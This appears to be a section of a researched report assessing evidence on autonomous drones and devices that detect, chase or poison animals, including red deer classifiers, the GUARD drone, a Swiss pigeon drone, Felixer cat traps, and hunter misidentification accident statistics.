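Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, tested something close to the agreement rule on video of red deer in Austria. Their program tracks each object separately in the colour and thermal videos, then checks whether the two tracks match. Over four flights, this reduced 94 tracks to 30, and all 30 were real animals. Part of the reduction probably comes from pairing tracks of the same animal, because an animal that both cameras see produces two. Even so, the result is good evidence that agreement removes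 shadows and sensor noise.

Agreement between the colour and heat cameras helps rule out shadows, which show up in colour but not in heat. It is less useful for ruling out calves, because a calf, like a deer, is a warm, four-legged animal that shows up on both. It mainly confirms that something is an animal, and the drone must still identify the species. Using both cameras, the same program named the species correctly in 96.0 per cent of cases, but the only choices were red deer, roe deer and wild boar.

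### Stags only

A farmer or forester may have permission to shoot only stags. The 2026 study of this problem by Markoff and colleagues gives the fullest account of what people and programs can detect in aerial images of deer. The program only had to distinguish stags from hinds and young deer, so the results don't show whether it can tell a deer from a cow, a stone or a person.

Three annotators with academic training in ecology examined 7,295 pairs of images, each a colour image and a thermal image of the same deer. They judged each pair from the colour image alone, the thermal image alone and both together. They could answer "male", "female/juvenile", "uncertain" or "occluded" (hidden). A pair counted as resolved if at least two annotators agreed on one of the first two answers.

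The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the resolved sets and tested it on flights left out of the training data. All three rows of accuracy figures in the table use the same correct labels, which come from the annotators' review of both images. The last three columns are for a version of the classifier that abstained when its score for "male" was between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Images used | Sets resolved by annotators | Accuracy without abstention | Share answered with abstention | Accuracy on those | Males it declined to classify |
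|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.0% | 93.6% | 79.3% | 98.0% | 36.3% |
| Thermal | 27.3% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 90.2% | 32.0% |
| Both | 52.8% | 95.4% | 75.3% | 98.9% | 45.9% |

Even with both images, the annotators could not settle the sex of nearly half the deer. They rarely contradicted one another outright, and all three gave different answers in only 177 sets. In 2,822 sets, most of them were uncertain because the images did not show the evidence they needed. The second image helped a great deal. It produced a majority for "male" in 99 sets that the annotators had left open or called female or young from colour alone, and it reversed 22 of the "male" labels they had given from colour. Markoff and colleagues treat these as changes rather than corrections, since the same three people made both judgements and nobody checked the animals themselves.

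Much of the uncertainty depends on the season. Growing antlers are full of blood and show up well in thermal images. By autumn they have hardened and cooled, and colour images show them better until the stags shed them in late winter. Using thermal images alone, the annotators identified three males in January and none in March or December. Using both thermal and colour images, they identified 57 in January and 13 in December. A drone meant to target only stags could therefore pass a test in July, when the classifiers' uncertainty was lowest, and be much less reliable in March.

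The accuracy of 95.4 per cent should be compared with 86 per cent, the score of a program that labelled no deer male, because 86 per cent of the resolved deer were females or young. The thermal classifier scored less than 86 per cent. The other measures that Markoff and colleagues report imply that the classifier with both images recognised about 81 per cent of the males, and that roughly one in seven of the deer it labelled male were not. If a stag-only drone fired according to these labels, about one shot in seven would hit a hind or a young deer.

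With both images, the classifier abstained on 21.2 per cent of the females and young, less than half the rate for males. It also had its highest error rate on males, so discarding many of them raised the average almost automatically, as Markoff and colleagues point out. A different classifier with the same limits of 0.35 and 0.65 abstained on only 2.1 per cent of the deer and reached 95.8 per cent. The two classifiers' scores aren't calibrated to a common scale, so the same limits produced far more abstentions with one than with the other.

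All these accuracies leave out the 47 per cent of image sets that the annotators could not resolve, because without a label there is no right answer to compare with. A drone over a real field would encounter such deer too. The classifier gave a definite label to all but 12.5 per cent of these unresolved sets, although ideally it would have declined to answer on most of them. This is the clearest measured case of a program giving definite answers where experts could not. Across all 7,295 sets, about 39 per cent received an answer that was both definite and demonstrably right.

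The video study that Markoff and colleagues published the same month handles difficult images differently. A stag's antlers may be visible from only some angles, so the program discards frames in which the deer is hidden and takes a vote among the rest. These frames provide more information than a hundred pictures of the same stone would, because the view of the antlers changes as the drone and the deer move. The program classified 25 of 26 deer correctly as adult male, adult female or young, compared with 20 of 26 for either camera alone. It misclassified one of the eight adult males.

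This is encouraging, but 26 deer is a small sample. One error in 26 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17 per cent, by the same standard as the rule of three. The program also failed to find three other deer. One had too little contrast with the ground, one lay very close to another deer, and the program could not separate the third, a hind, from her calf. This last error would lower a survey's total by one, but a drone permitted to shoot hinds and not calves could kill the calf if the program put both animals in one box.

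### Night counts

Some researchers have checked drone counts against herds of known size, which avoids hand-drawn labels. In 2021 a pilot flew a drone with a thermal camera over a deer park in northern Germany at night. He then counted the red deer in the images himself, without knowing how many the park held. From 100 metres, his average count was within 1 per cent of the true number in early winter and early summer. From 120 metres in late winter, it was 17 per cent too low. Counts from single flights ranged from 11 deer too few to three too many. In early summer he found all five of the park's adult stags on every flight from 100 metres, but in winter he couldn't tell the sexes apart.

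Beaver (2020) tested a thermal drone in Alabama around sunrise and sunset, over an enclosed herd of between 151 and 163 white-tailed deer. The time of day also mattered in Texas. Pfeffer, Foster and Kinsey (2024), in *Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Equipped with Thermal Cameras*, report that morning flights over a herd of known size found almost all the deer, while afternoon flights found fewer.

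An accurate count doesn't prove that the observer identified each animal correctly. If the observer misses one deer and counts another twice, the errors cancel and the total is still right. In an enclosure that holds only red deer, the observer also has no chance to mistake a cow for a deer. Errors don't cancel when a drone uses force, because failing to chase a deer doesn't make up for chasing a cow's calf.

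These counts and the tests on cattle and Pampas deer all predate 2025. The red deer studies of 2026 use a large general-purpose image model to describe each picture. Markoff and colleagues say that classifiers built on such models handle faint details better than small specialised detectors, but on thermal images alone a specialised detector did better, with an accuracy of 92.4 per cent. The newer work has also moved towards finer distinctions among deer, such as sex and age, and its species test included no cattle, sheep, dogs or people.

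Companies have begun to offer such systems too. Roke's *Using defence AI technology to manage our environment* (2025) describes how the defence company adapted a program for spotting drones to count Scottish deer and sort them into males, females and young. Roke says this did not reduce accuracy, but gives no figures. The project does show that much of the same software can be used to spot drones or count deer if it is trained on different pictures.

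### What the pictures leave out

A test on images can count only the errors that someone can see in the images. A fawn under long grass or a walker under a tree may leave no visible trace, so no one labels it and the test does not count it as missed. Hidden animals are common. Lee and colleagues estimated from the decline in sightings with distance that their drone had found about 34 per cent of the water deer within range, or 51 per cent under a different statistical model. *Imperfect detection and wildlife density estimation using aerial surveys* found that people watching infrared video also overlooked white-tailed deer, and that two viewers agreed more often when they had a colour camera as well.

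People hardly appear in these collections. Roca and colleagues (2025) had six images with people for training and two for checking the detector during training, compared with 275 and 91 for cows. Two images are too few to test whether a detector recognises people, let alone someone kneeling by a fence, sleeping in the grass or sitting under an umbrella. Posture matters because the images are taken from above. At the resolution used in the search for fawns, an adult human lying down would be about 30 thermal pixels long, similar in length to an adult red deer. A convincing test would need thousands of encounters with people in the postures and clothing actually seen on farms.

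The pictures also show deer that are not being chased, because survey pilots fly high enough to keep the animals calm. The marsh deer did not flee from a drone at 45 metres, and the researchers on the Pampas deer project found that they had to stay at least 25 metres up. When a drone chases deer, it comes in low and the deer bunch together, run and jump into cover, so the camera records them from new angles and with more blur. By the time the next decision is due, the drone's own action has changed the conditions from those its detector was tested in.

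Surveys also leave plenty of time to check results. The first marsh deer detector processed its photographs on a server at about three images a second, and an expert could review any of its findings later. The program that classified red deer by sex could combine votes from every clear frame of an animal before giving an answer. A drone that shoots has to decide while the deer is still in view, and an expert who reviews the images afterward can identify what it hit but can't prevent a mistake.

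## Field trials of machines that act on animals by themselves

Field trials are needed to learn what a machine does to animals, because tests on images show only what its detector finds. In a field trial, researchers run the whole machine outdoors and count what it chases, sprays or shoots. Researchers have described a drone that chases deer in Minnesota, a drone that chases pigeons in Switzerland and a device that sprays poison onto feral cats in Australia. The evidence for the Australian device is by far the best, but that device stays in one place, unlike a drone.

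### A drone that chases deer in Minnesota

GUARD, a drone designed by Temesgen and colleagues, is similar to the one in the farmer's deer field. The team designed it for a 13-acre vegetable farm near Woodbury, where deer often return once they have found food.

The drone is a quadcopter with a camera and a small onboard computer. It follows a route through points 38 metres apart, which a planning program arranges to save battery. A detector searches each camera frame for deer in less than 25 milliseconds. A filter tracks each detection from frame to frame and discards those that score below a threshold or lie in parts of the map the camera can't see. A supervising program decides whether the drone keeps to its route, goes after the deer or flies back to charge. The team trains this program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and shifts towards those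 that earn more reward.

The supervising program works from a summary that includes the detector's confidence, the battery level and the points on the route, but no pictures. If the detector gives a high score to a farm worker bending over the lettuces, the supervising program has no information it could use to overrule the detector. Its reward has no term for leaving people alone, so only the battery power and time used by a false chase count against chasing the worker. The geofence in the drone's name is a boundary on its map that keeps it on the farm and away from obstacles. It doesn't keep the drone away from the worker or the farm dog, because they are inside the boundary too.

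The team tuned the detector on a public collection of images of barasingha, a South Asian deer, and tested it on other images from the same collection. The deer that damage crops in the Midwest are a different species, the white-tailed deer. Temesgen and colleagues expect the detector to work elsewhere because the collection's scenes are varied, but they cite earlier research in which programs trained on clean stock photographs did poorly on pictures from farms.

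Temesgen and colleagues report an accuracy of 92 per cent, a true-positive rate (recall) of 0.69 and a false-positive rate of 0.00. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the recall means that the detector missed about three deer in ten. Accuracy could reach 92 per cent if the count included about three non-deer items for every deer and the detector got all of those right, but they don't explain what they counted.

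The reported false-positive rate of 0.00 can't mean that the detector raised no false alarms, if all the figures come from the same test. A detector that found 69 per cent of the deer and never marked anything else would have an F1 of 0.82, but the best F1 reported at any threshold is 0.69. The false alarms may have been a small share of a very large number of background patches, rounded down to 0.00. If the recall of 0.69 was measured at the threshold with the best F1, which was the one chosen, then precision there was also about 0.69, and roughly three in ten detections were wrong.

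There is little evidence from the field. The conclusion of GUARD mentions "small-plot trials", but its introduction describes field validation of the supervising program as ongoing, and a later passage says the first controlled trials on a small plot are still to come. Temesgen and colleagues do not report how many deer, or anything else, the drone chased outdoors. GUARD shows that students and researchers can assemble such a drone from cheap parts, but it does not yet show that the drone would chase only deer.

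### Pigeons on a Swiss roof

*Autonomous Detection and Deterrence of Pigeons on Buildings by Drones* (2022), by Fabrizio Schiano and colleagues, describes a system that monitors a roof with a camera and sends out a drone when pigeons land. A neural network draws a box around each pigeon, and the system converts the box into map coordinates using the camera's known position and direction. An ordinary commercial drone flies to that spot, hovers for 5 to 15 seconds and returns.

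The drone flew 55 times in five days. On those days, Schiano and colleagues found significantly fewer pigeons and shorter stays than on 21 days without the drone. According to Wevolver's *Autonomous drones, triggered by a machine learning algorithm* (2022), the average stay fell from about two and a half hours (8,848 seconds) to just under five minutes (290 seconds). Five days are too few to show whether pigeons get used to the drone, as they do to many other deterrents.

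Wevolver also reports that the network mistook metal objects on the roof for pigeons and missed pigeons that were partly hidden. These errors mattered little here because a drone that hovers over a piece of metal does no harm, but they would matter more if the system shot at what it found.

Schiano and colleagues call the system fully autonomous, but because of local rules on flying drones over populated areas, a person triggered every flight after the software recommended it. This step added about 22 seconds to a cycle of nearly two minutes. The person could also have stopped any flight that looked wrong, so the 55 flights can't count as 55 decisions by the software alone. The trial is good evidence that a drone can chase pigeons off a roof, but much weaker evidence that it would choose its targets correctly without supervision.

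### How a Felixer picks out a cat

Feral cats have helped to wipe out many of Australia's native mammals, and they are hard to poison with bait because they prefer live prey. The Felixer uses their grooming habit instead. It is a box beside a track or fence that squirts a gel containing the poison sodium fluoroacetate (1080) onto the side of a passing cat, which then licks the gel off. It also targets foxes.

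*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) explains how the device selects its targets. Most Felixers decide using four laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to whatever crosses their beams, rather than pictures. Two are activation sensors at about the height of a cat's body, and two are blocking sensors, one above and one below. The Felixer fires only if an animal interrupts both activation beams at once without setting off a blocking sensor. An animal taller than 46 centimetres breaks the top beam, and one with a low belly breaks the bottom beam.

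The time between the first activation beam and the second must also fit a walking cat or fox, which usually takes 250 to 600 milliseconds. A hopping wallaby tends to be faster and a grazing kangaroo slower. Both beams must also detect the animal at nearly the same distance, which means it is side-on. If something breaks the top beam, the device shuts down for about a minute, in case a tall animal has stopped and is about to crouch. A camera photographs every event, whether or not the device fires, so researchers can check each decision.

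The Felixer's target profile is much narrower than the weight that sets off a mine, but it still describes only a shape and a gait, which pet cats share with feral ones. Whether a cat is feral depends on its history, which the sensors can't measure, just as a camera can't detect whose tank is in view. Read and colleagues dealt with the problem by placing the devices at least five kilometres from any house. They also describe a collar, then under development, that would switch off a Felixer when a pet wearing it approached.

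### What it mistook for a cat

Read and colleagues tested the Felixer at five sites in South Australia, mostly in a photo-only mode in which the device records its decision but doesn't fire. It identified 82 per cent of 66 passing cats and all five foxes as targets, and none of 269 people or 226 vehicles. But it also identified as targets 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs.

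The sensor records show that most of the wallaby errors came from a single device, where nobody had cleared away a rock that blocked the bottom sensor. Some kangaroos had crouched below the top beam and then stretched forward through the other two. One dog was a pug about the size of a cat, and the other was a larger dog that had crouched. In each case the Felixer correctly applied its rule to an animal that happened to fit the rule.

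Tasmania has native carnivores that fit the Felixer's profile of a cat more often. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals with the device in photo-only mode, some in the wild and some in wildlife parks. The researchers were most worried about quolls, spotted carnivores about as big as a cat or smaller. The Felixer identified only one of 507 passing spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of 154 eastern quolls. Quolls have shorter legs than cats, so their bodies probably block the bottom beam, and most ran past the device, whereas a cat would walk.

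The Felixer mistook Tasmanian devils for targets much more often, in 23.1 per cent of 528 passes. It identified cats as targets in 48.1 per cent of passes, so the likelihood ratio between cats and devils is only about two. If devils walked past an armed Felixer twice as often as cats, about half of its shots at the two species would hit devils, which are endangered. The Felixer identified wombats as targets in 12 per cent of passes, but this is based on only 25 passes.

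No trial on the mainland could have found this failure, because wild devils live in Tasmania. The Felixer had a good record with dozens of other species but failed badly on the devil, which has a cat's size, shape and walk. Rickards and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to arm a Felixer to survey the local animals first. A deer drone could fail in the same way on a goat or a small brown calf that no one had thought to include in the test.

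### Fewer mistakes, fewer cats

A Felixer has no threshold on a confidence score, but its users can choose between a stricter set of rules, called "conservative", and a looser one, called "standard". Wayne, Chambers and colleagues tried both in forests in Western Australia (*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, 2023).

With the conservative setting, the Felixer mistook a non-target animal for a target once in 4,296 detections, when it misidentified a tammar wallaby. With the standard setting, it made 28 such mistakes in 3,733 detections, about thirty times the rate. Eighteen of the 28 animals were woylies, small marsupials, and the rest were kangaroos and wallabies. The two settings ran partly at different sites, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Felixer mistook none of 933 woylies for targets with the conservative setting. Armed devices fired on a smaller share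 of passing cats with the conservative setting, 31 per cent compared with 42 per cent with the standard one, although the 42 per cent figure comes from only 12 passes.

Only seven of the 29 mistakes led to a shot, because the other 22 happened in photo-only mode. But photo-only testing may not show how well a device will identify its targets once armed. On its conservative setting, the Felixer identified 52 per cent of passing cats when unarmed and 31 per cent when armed. Wayne and colleagues aren't certain why, but think it has to do with the cats' behaviour and fate. An unarmed device can repeatedly identify a cat that is easy to recognise, whereas an armed one kills that cat and is left with cats that walk past at awkward angles. A drone may likewise meet a different mix of animals, behaving differently, when its weapon is disabled than when it is armed.

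*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest trial, which ran up to nine armed devices at a time over 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert. The devices fired on 292 of 1,144 passes by cats, with rates from 20.2 to 43.9 per cent depending on the model and setting. These rates are far below the 82 per cent in the first field trial. Pedler and colleagues suggest that software changes after the earlier trials had made the targeting stricter.

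Failing to fire at a cat matters little if the cat comes back. When one young cat got into a fenced reserve, a Felixer photographed it six times without firing and killed it on the seventh pass, 30 days after the cat was discovered. Deer also return to fields where they have found food, so the same delay could be acceptable in a deer drone.

### Eleven wrong shots in thirty months

The devices in the desert also fired 11 times at things other than cats or foxes. Eight of these shots were at red kangaroos, one at a euro (another kind of kangaroo), one at a bilby (a long-eared marsupial) and one at a tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm. All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours. None of the 273 passing people or 2,389 vehicles set off a shot.

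Pedler and colleagues summarise this as 99.93 per cent specificity, the share of non-target passes at which the devices did not fire. The number is correct but easy to read too much into, because about 70 per cent of those passes were rodents, vehicles, or moving plants and other events with no obvious animal, and most of these look nothing like a cat to the sensors. For kangaroos alone, the devices fired in about 0.65 per cent of passes, nearly ten times the overall rate. The kangaroo rate was 2.25 per cent with the standard setting and 0.41 per cent with the conservative one.

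The devices fired 304 times, 293 of them at cats or foxes, so their precision was 96.4 per cent. About one shot in 28 was at the wrong thing, even though the devices fired at only about one in 1,500 non-targets. Specificity also doesn't measure the share of shots that go wrong, which rises when targets are rare. Cats made up only one in 15 of the recorded events, and rarity lowered the deer drone's precision on the hillside in the same way.

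The wrong shots probably did no lasting damage. Many Australian animals tolerate 1080 far better than cats do, because it occurs in native plants. An average female red kangaroo would have to swallow about ten cartridges' worth to reach the dose that kills half of such animals. The choice of poison is therefore a second safeguard that works even when the sensors fail, and a rifle has no equivalent.

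The device didn't always kill the cats it correctly identified. In the main part of the trial, the researchers know of 24 cats that survived a firing, 18 of them because staff had loaded too few cartridges. Other failures included a spring that stuck and a software fault that delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds, long enough for the cat to walk clear. A similar delay on a drone with a gun could make it miss the deer. Poisoned cats with tracking collars died 230 to 700 metres from the device, where scavengers could reach the carcasses, so Pedler and colleagues advise caution near houses.

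The newest model in the trial added a camera and an image-recognition program. It fired on 43.9 per cent of passing cats and on nothing else, but it was in use for only 601 device-nights (one device running for one night). The older models made 11 mistakes in 4,723 device-nights. At their average rate, one would expect about 1.4 mistakes in 601 device-nights, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. The camera model may therefore be more accurate than the older ones, or it may have avoided mistakes by luck. South West NRM's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a newer trial of the camera model, with more devices, which ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026 in the forests where Wayne and colleagues had worked. That trial should provide many more device-nights.

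The software also kept changing. The manufacturer issued 11 upgrades during the 30 months, so the total describes a series of slightly different machines.

### Why people need a separate count

In some trials, the devices fired on no non-target animals. In Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*, six devices fired on 13 of 20 cats and on none of more than 1,300 other animals. In the best-documented of these trials, *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) set 20 armed Felixers in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres for six weeks. The devices fired on 33 of 43 passing cats and on none of 1,024 non-targets, and the number of cats in the paddock fell by nearly two-thirds.

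There were no wrong shots in 1,024 passes, so by the rule of three the rate of wrong shots was probably below about 0.3 per cent. That is well within the 5 per cent limit that Moseby and colleagues had set in advance. But the 1,024 passes include 358 by birds, 201 by vehicles and 246 where the researchers weren't sure what had passed. Two devices accounted for 78 per cent of the bird passes, largely because the same few species kept standing in front of them, so there were fewer than 1,024 independent encounters.

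Only 30 of the passes were by people. For these, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent, so on this evidence alone the device might spray as many as one in ten people who walk past.

People need to be counted separately because the device holds fire for different reasons with different objects. It doesn't fire at a small bird because the bird is too low to reach the activation beams, and it doesn't fire at a car because the car breaks the top beam. Results for birds and cars therefore don't show whether it would hold fire for a person, however many birds are counted. Averaging people with birds also treats shooting a hiker as equal to shooting a magpie, and the birds dominate the result because there are more of them.

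The table brings the five main trials together. "Targeted" includes identifications in photo-only mode.

| Trial | Passing cats targeted | Non-targets targeted | People targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues | 82% | 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos, 2 of 25 dogs | 0 of 269 |
| Moseby and colleagues | 77% | 0 of 1,024 | 0 of 30 |
| Rickards and colleagues | 48% | 23.1% of devils, 12% of wombats, 0.19% of spotted-tailed quolls | left out of the analysis |
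| Wayne and colleagues | 31% conservative, 42% standard (armed) | 1 of 4,296 conservative, 28 of 3,733 standard | 0 of 654 |
| Pedler and colleagues | 20.2–43.9% | 11 of about 16,280 | 0 of 273 |

The last column adds up to 1,226 passes by people with no mistakes, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about one in 400. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a mistake. Even the limit of one in 400 assumes that results from different models with different software can be combined, and that the people were typical. The 654 passes in Western Australia were all by field staff, who knew what the box was and presumably walked past it upright.

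The true rate for such people is probably far lower than one in 400, because an adult on foot breaks the top beam, which blocks the shot. That follows from the beam's height and doesn't depend on the number of trials. But a toddler on hands and knees may well be between 23 and 46 centimetres high with a gap under the belly, and the crouching dog shows that a low posture can leave the top beam unbroken. A useful count for people would therefore have to be mostly of children and of adults who crouch, crawl or lie down, and none of the five trials reports such a count.

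The researchers don't rely on the sensors alone to protect people. Wayne and colleagues put their devices on minor tracks closed to the public, and Read and colleagues put up warning signs. Read and colleagues also calculate that a child of 18 kilograms would have to swallow three full doses to reach the level that kills half of those exposed, and an adult more than 12. Without those precautions, 1,226 clean passes would be weak evidence for the safety of leaving a lethal machine beside a footpath. A farmer with an armed deer drone would depend much more on the drone recognising people, because a bullet can kill on impact, while the poison has to be swallowed.

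The inventors of the Felixer have also been closely involved in testing it. John Read works with Ecological Horizons, the company that invented the device and holds the patent. He is an author of the reports on four of the five trials in the table, and he reviewed the fifth report. His involvement is a reason to want independent trials, but the published record doesn't look like salesmanship, since it includes the rock, the pug and the devils, all of which Read helped report.

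### What a fixed machine controls

The Felixer's record depends heavily on its being stationary. The installer sets the maximum distance, up to about four metres, and points the device across a track so that most animals pass side-on. It ignores those that don't. The installer also chooses the background. Wayne and colleagues set their Felixers on flat, compacted ground and, where necessary, built a backdrop out of local plants.

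Small lapses in this preparation caused many of the errors. In the first trial, one uncleared rock led to most of the cases in which the device mistook a wallaby for a target. At another location, sloping ground set off the bottom sensor, and the device failed to identify five passing cats as targets. The shot at the bilby came after staff had dragged the ground in front of the device to look for cat tracks. A drone that crosses a whole farm has far more to deal with than a machine carefully set up to watch four metres of track. Its distance from the animal, its angle and the ground behind the animal change from second to second, and no one can prepare the ground beforehand.

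Distance is especially important because the Felixer uses it to measure an animal's size. A small animal nearby can look as big as a large one further away, so a drone with only a camera has to work out the scale from its height and the slope of the land. If it gets the scale wrong, it may confuse a calf with a deer that covers the same number of pixels.

Devices that stay in one place are also easier to test. Read and colleagues ran each device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks where it would later fire, so the animals that passed were a fair sample of those that would pass in the next few weeks. If a site proves unsuitable, someone can move the device, as Wayne and colleagues did with one that stood among too many woylies. Two weeks of trial flights would tell the deer farmer less, because the drone meets new places and animals on each route, and any of those animals could cause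 the same kind of problem as the Tasmanian devil did.

The Felixer is also silent and still, and animals mostly walk past it normally. The timing rule depends on this, since a startled cat runs. A drone that flies in low makes both its targets and the other animals in the field run.

The pigeon system lies between the two, because its drone moves but its camera stays on the roof and always has the same background. It still mistook metal objects for pigeons, but an object that stays put will cause the same false alarm in the same place every day, so someone can mark that place on the image and tell the system to ignore it. GUARD has both its camera and its means of deterrence on the drone, so it has neither advantage.

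A roaming machine can still control some of the conditions under which it uses force. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, that searches the Great Barrier Reef for crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and injects them with a lethal dose. The needle reaches only what the robot is touching, so little force reaches anything else. A starfish also moves slowly enough for the robot to look again from close up before it acts, though the robot could still misidentify its target.

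A disadvantage of a fixed machine is that the animal has to come to it. Four of the 20 Felixers in the fenced paddock never recorded a cat, and some cats in that trial and in Western Australia turned away before reaching the sensors. A drone can go to the deer, which is the reason for using one. But the farmer could let the drone act only over one strip along the edge of the beans, from a set height and angle, after weeks of unarmed flights there. It would miss deer that came in from the other side, but its test results would be a much better guide to how it would perform when armed.

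## Human hunters and human supervisors

A farmer who doesn't trust an armed drone will probably ask a hunter to deal with the deer, but hunters sometimes shoot people. Official accident records give a rough idea of how safe a drone would have to be to match a hunter. They are also relevant to a common proposal for making such a drone safe by having a person approve every shot.

### How often hunters take a person for an animal

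In April 2026 a hunter in New Zealand's Ruahine Ranges mistook a member of another hunting party for an animal and shot them dead at close range. According to the NZ Mountain Safety Council's *MSC Responds to Hunting Fatality in Ruahine Ranges* (2026), such mistakes killed about four people a year in the early 1980s. In the ten years to 2025 the average was one death every two years, but there has now been one in each of the past four years.

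*Not just townies and tourists involved in hunting injuries* (Edwards, 2019) gives the Council's figures for 2007 to 2016. Forty-one people died while hunting, many in falls or by drowning. Other hunters accidentally shot 14 of the 41, and in nine of those cases the shooter had misidentified the target. Nearly 170,000 New Zealanders hunt each year, for 18 days on average, so there was about one death from misidentification for every 3.4 million hunting days.

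American agencies count injuries as well as deaths. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department's *Texas Hunting Accident Report 2025* (2025) lists 83 shootings over five years, including two in which the shooter mistook a person for game. The Pennsylvania Game Commission's *Pennsylvania 2025 Hunting-Related Shooting Incident Annual Report* (2026) shows a much higher share, three out of 13. All three shooters were hunting turkeys, and one victim had been imitating turkey calls. Maryland DNR's *Maryland Hunting Accident Report FY25* lists no such case, but only two of that year's accidents involved a second person.

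| Place and years | Total | Person taken for an animal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2007–16 | 41 hunting deaths | 9 (22%) | 1 per 3.4 million hunting days |
| Texas, 2021–25 | 83 shootings | 2 (2%) | 1 per 3.1 million annual licences |
| Pennsylvania, 2025 | 13 shootings | 3 (23%) | 1 per 277,000 licensed hunters |

The share depends heavily on what people hunt. In Texas, 11 of the 26 shootings in 2025 happened on dove hunts, where a hunter may swing a shotgun after a flying bird and hit someone nearby. In New Zealand, deer hunters often search thick bush for a partly hidden animal, and misidentification caused 38 per cent of deaths among big-game hunters.

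Stray force was the more common problem in both American states. In Texas, 12 of the 26 people shot in 2025 were out of the shooter's sight or had moved into the line of fire. Seven of Pennsylvania's 13 shootings happened on deer hunts, and none of the shooters in those seven mistook a person for a deer. Three of the seven victims were in the line of fire, including a 16-year-old hit by a slug that had passed through a deer.

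Hunting has also become much safer. Texas had 12.6 accidents per 100,000 licences in 1966 and 2.1 in 2025. Pennsylvania had 552 hunting-related shootings in 1960, and it credits compulsory hunter education and bright orange clothing for the decline since then. A drone should therefore be compared with today's trained hunters.

### Seeing a deer that isn't there

Some shooters barely look at their target before firing. The Iowa DNR reports that in July 2025 a person with a shotgun mistook moving leaves for a groundhog and shot a nine-year-old boy who was fishing from a riverbank. One of the Pennsylvania turkey hunters saw movement, thought he saw a red head, and fired.

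Other hunters look carefully and still misidentify their target. Wilderlife (2022) describes an extremely experienced New Zealand hunter who thought he saw two deer in the bush. He looked with the naked eye and then through his rifle scope at different magnifications, and moved from side to side for other angles. He believed he saw antlers on one animal, though these may have been branches, and watched the other walk away. He then fired from 20 metres and killed his hunting companion.

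Wilson and Bridges (2015), in *Mistaken-for-Game Hunting Accidents*, attribute such cases to the way the brain fills in a partial view. A hunter who has recently seen a deer nearby expects to see another, so a brown patch behind some ferns looks like part of one. He then gives more weight to whatever fits a deer and tends to overlook the rest. In a 2012 case, investigators thought the shooter had taken fern fronds for antlers, a camouflaged backpack for a deer's back and his friend's hair for its coat. He had moved for a better view and checked again, and he was completely certain when he fired.

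This would also explain how a hunter can shoot someone wearing bright orange or carrying a dead stag's antlers upside down on a pack. Looking for longer doesn't necessarily help, because the hunter already believes the shape is a deer. A drone has a similar problem when a warm stone looks like a deer in every frame.

Wilson and Bridges also cite a police study of 33 fatal deer-hunting accidents in New Zealand. Misidentification was the main factor in 64 per cent of them, and more than two-thirds of the shooters were experienced. Experience therefore isn't enough to prevent the mistake, though these figures don't show that it makes hunters more dangerous, since experienced hunters probably do much of the hunting. In an older American study, a detective in Maine examined 219 such accidents and gave the shooters perception tests. The shooters were almost always quicker than average to say what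 a picture showed as it slowly became clear.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Wilson and Bridges wrote their paper for an organisation called Hunter Safety Lab, and it ends by recommending technological warning systems. They acknowledge that little research has been done on hunters themselves and that most of their argument rests on findings from other fields.

A hunter using a thermal sight can still mistake a person for game. In December 2025 a man hunting feral hogs at night in Texas saw another man's heat through a thermal sight, took him for game and shot him in the leg. Wearing an orange jacket doesn't help, because a thermal sight doesn't show colour.

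### Rules a drone could follow

The NZ Mountain Safety Council tells hunters to assume that any shape, sound, colour or movement is a person until they have confirmed otherwise, and not to aim before then. It also tells them to know where everyone in their own party and any other party nearby is, and to check the animal's species, sex and age. Hunter-Ed, which offers hunter-education courses, tells hunters to use binoculars to identify the target and the backstop, which is whatever is behind the target to stop the bullet.

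A drone could follow some of these rules more consistently than a person. Wilson and Bridges doubt that hunters can keep assuming every movement is a person for long, because doing so goes against years of habit. A program can hold fire by default no matter how many deer it has seen. But it would also need a detector that can recognise people.

A drone could also keep track of people who carry a radio beacon, much as armies use GPS to show soldiers where their allies are. This might have prevented many of the New Zealand deaths, since about 80 per cent of the people hunters misidentified were in the shooter's own party. It wouldn't protect the family by the farmer's hedge, who carry no beacons. People can also wander into a geofenced area, just as the man killed at 20 metres had wandered out of the area he had agreed to hunt in.

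Bright clothing helps only if the shooter's eyes or camera can distinguish it. None of the three Pennsylvania victims whom hunters mistook for turkeys wore fluorescent orange, while all five victims in the line of fire did. This suggests that orange protects people better against being mistaken for game than against stray shots, although eight cases are very few. A drone with a colour camera could treat orange as a sign of a person, but it would need another safeguard after dark.

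A drone could only partly follow the rule about the backstop. It could rule out any shot towards a house or road on its map, but the map wouldn't show a walker behind a hedge, and a human hunter couldn't see the walker either.

### Why the rates don't compare

One death in 3.4 million hunting days can't be compared directly with a drone's error rate, because on most hunting days there may be nobody close enough for the hunter to mistake for a deer. Nobody records how often this kind of encounter happens, but if it happens once in 100 days, the rate is one death in 34,000 encounters. The New Zealand total also includes days spent hunting ducks and rabbits, so the rate per day of deer hunting is probably higher.

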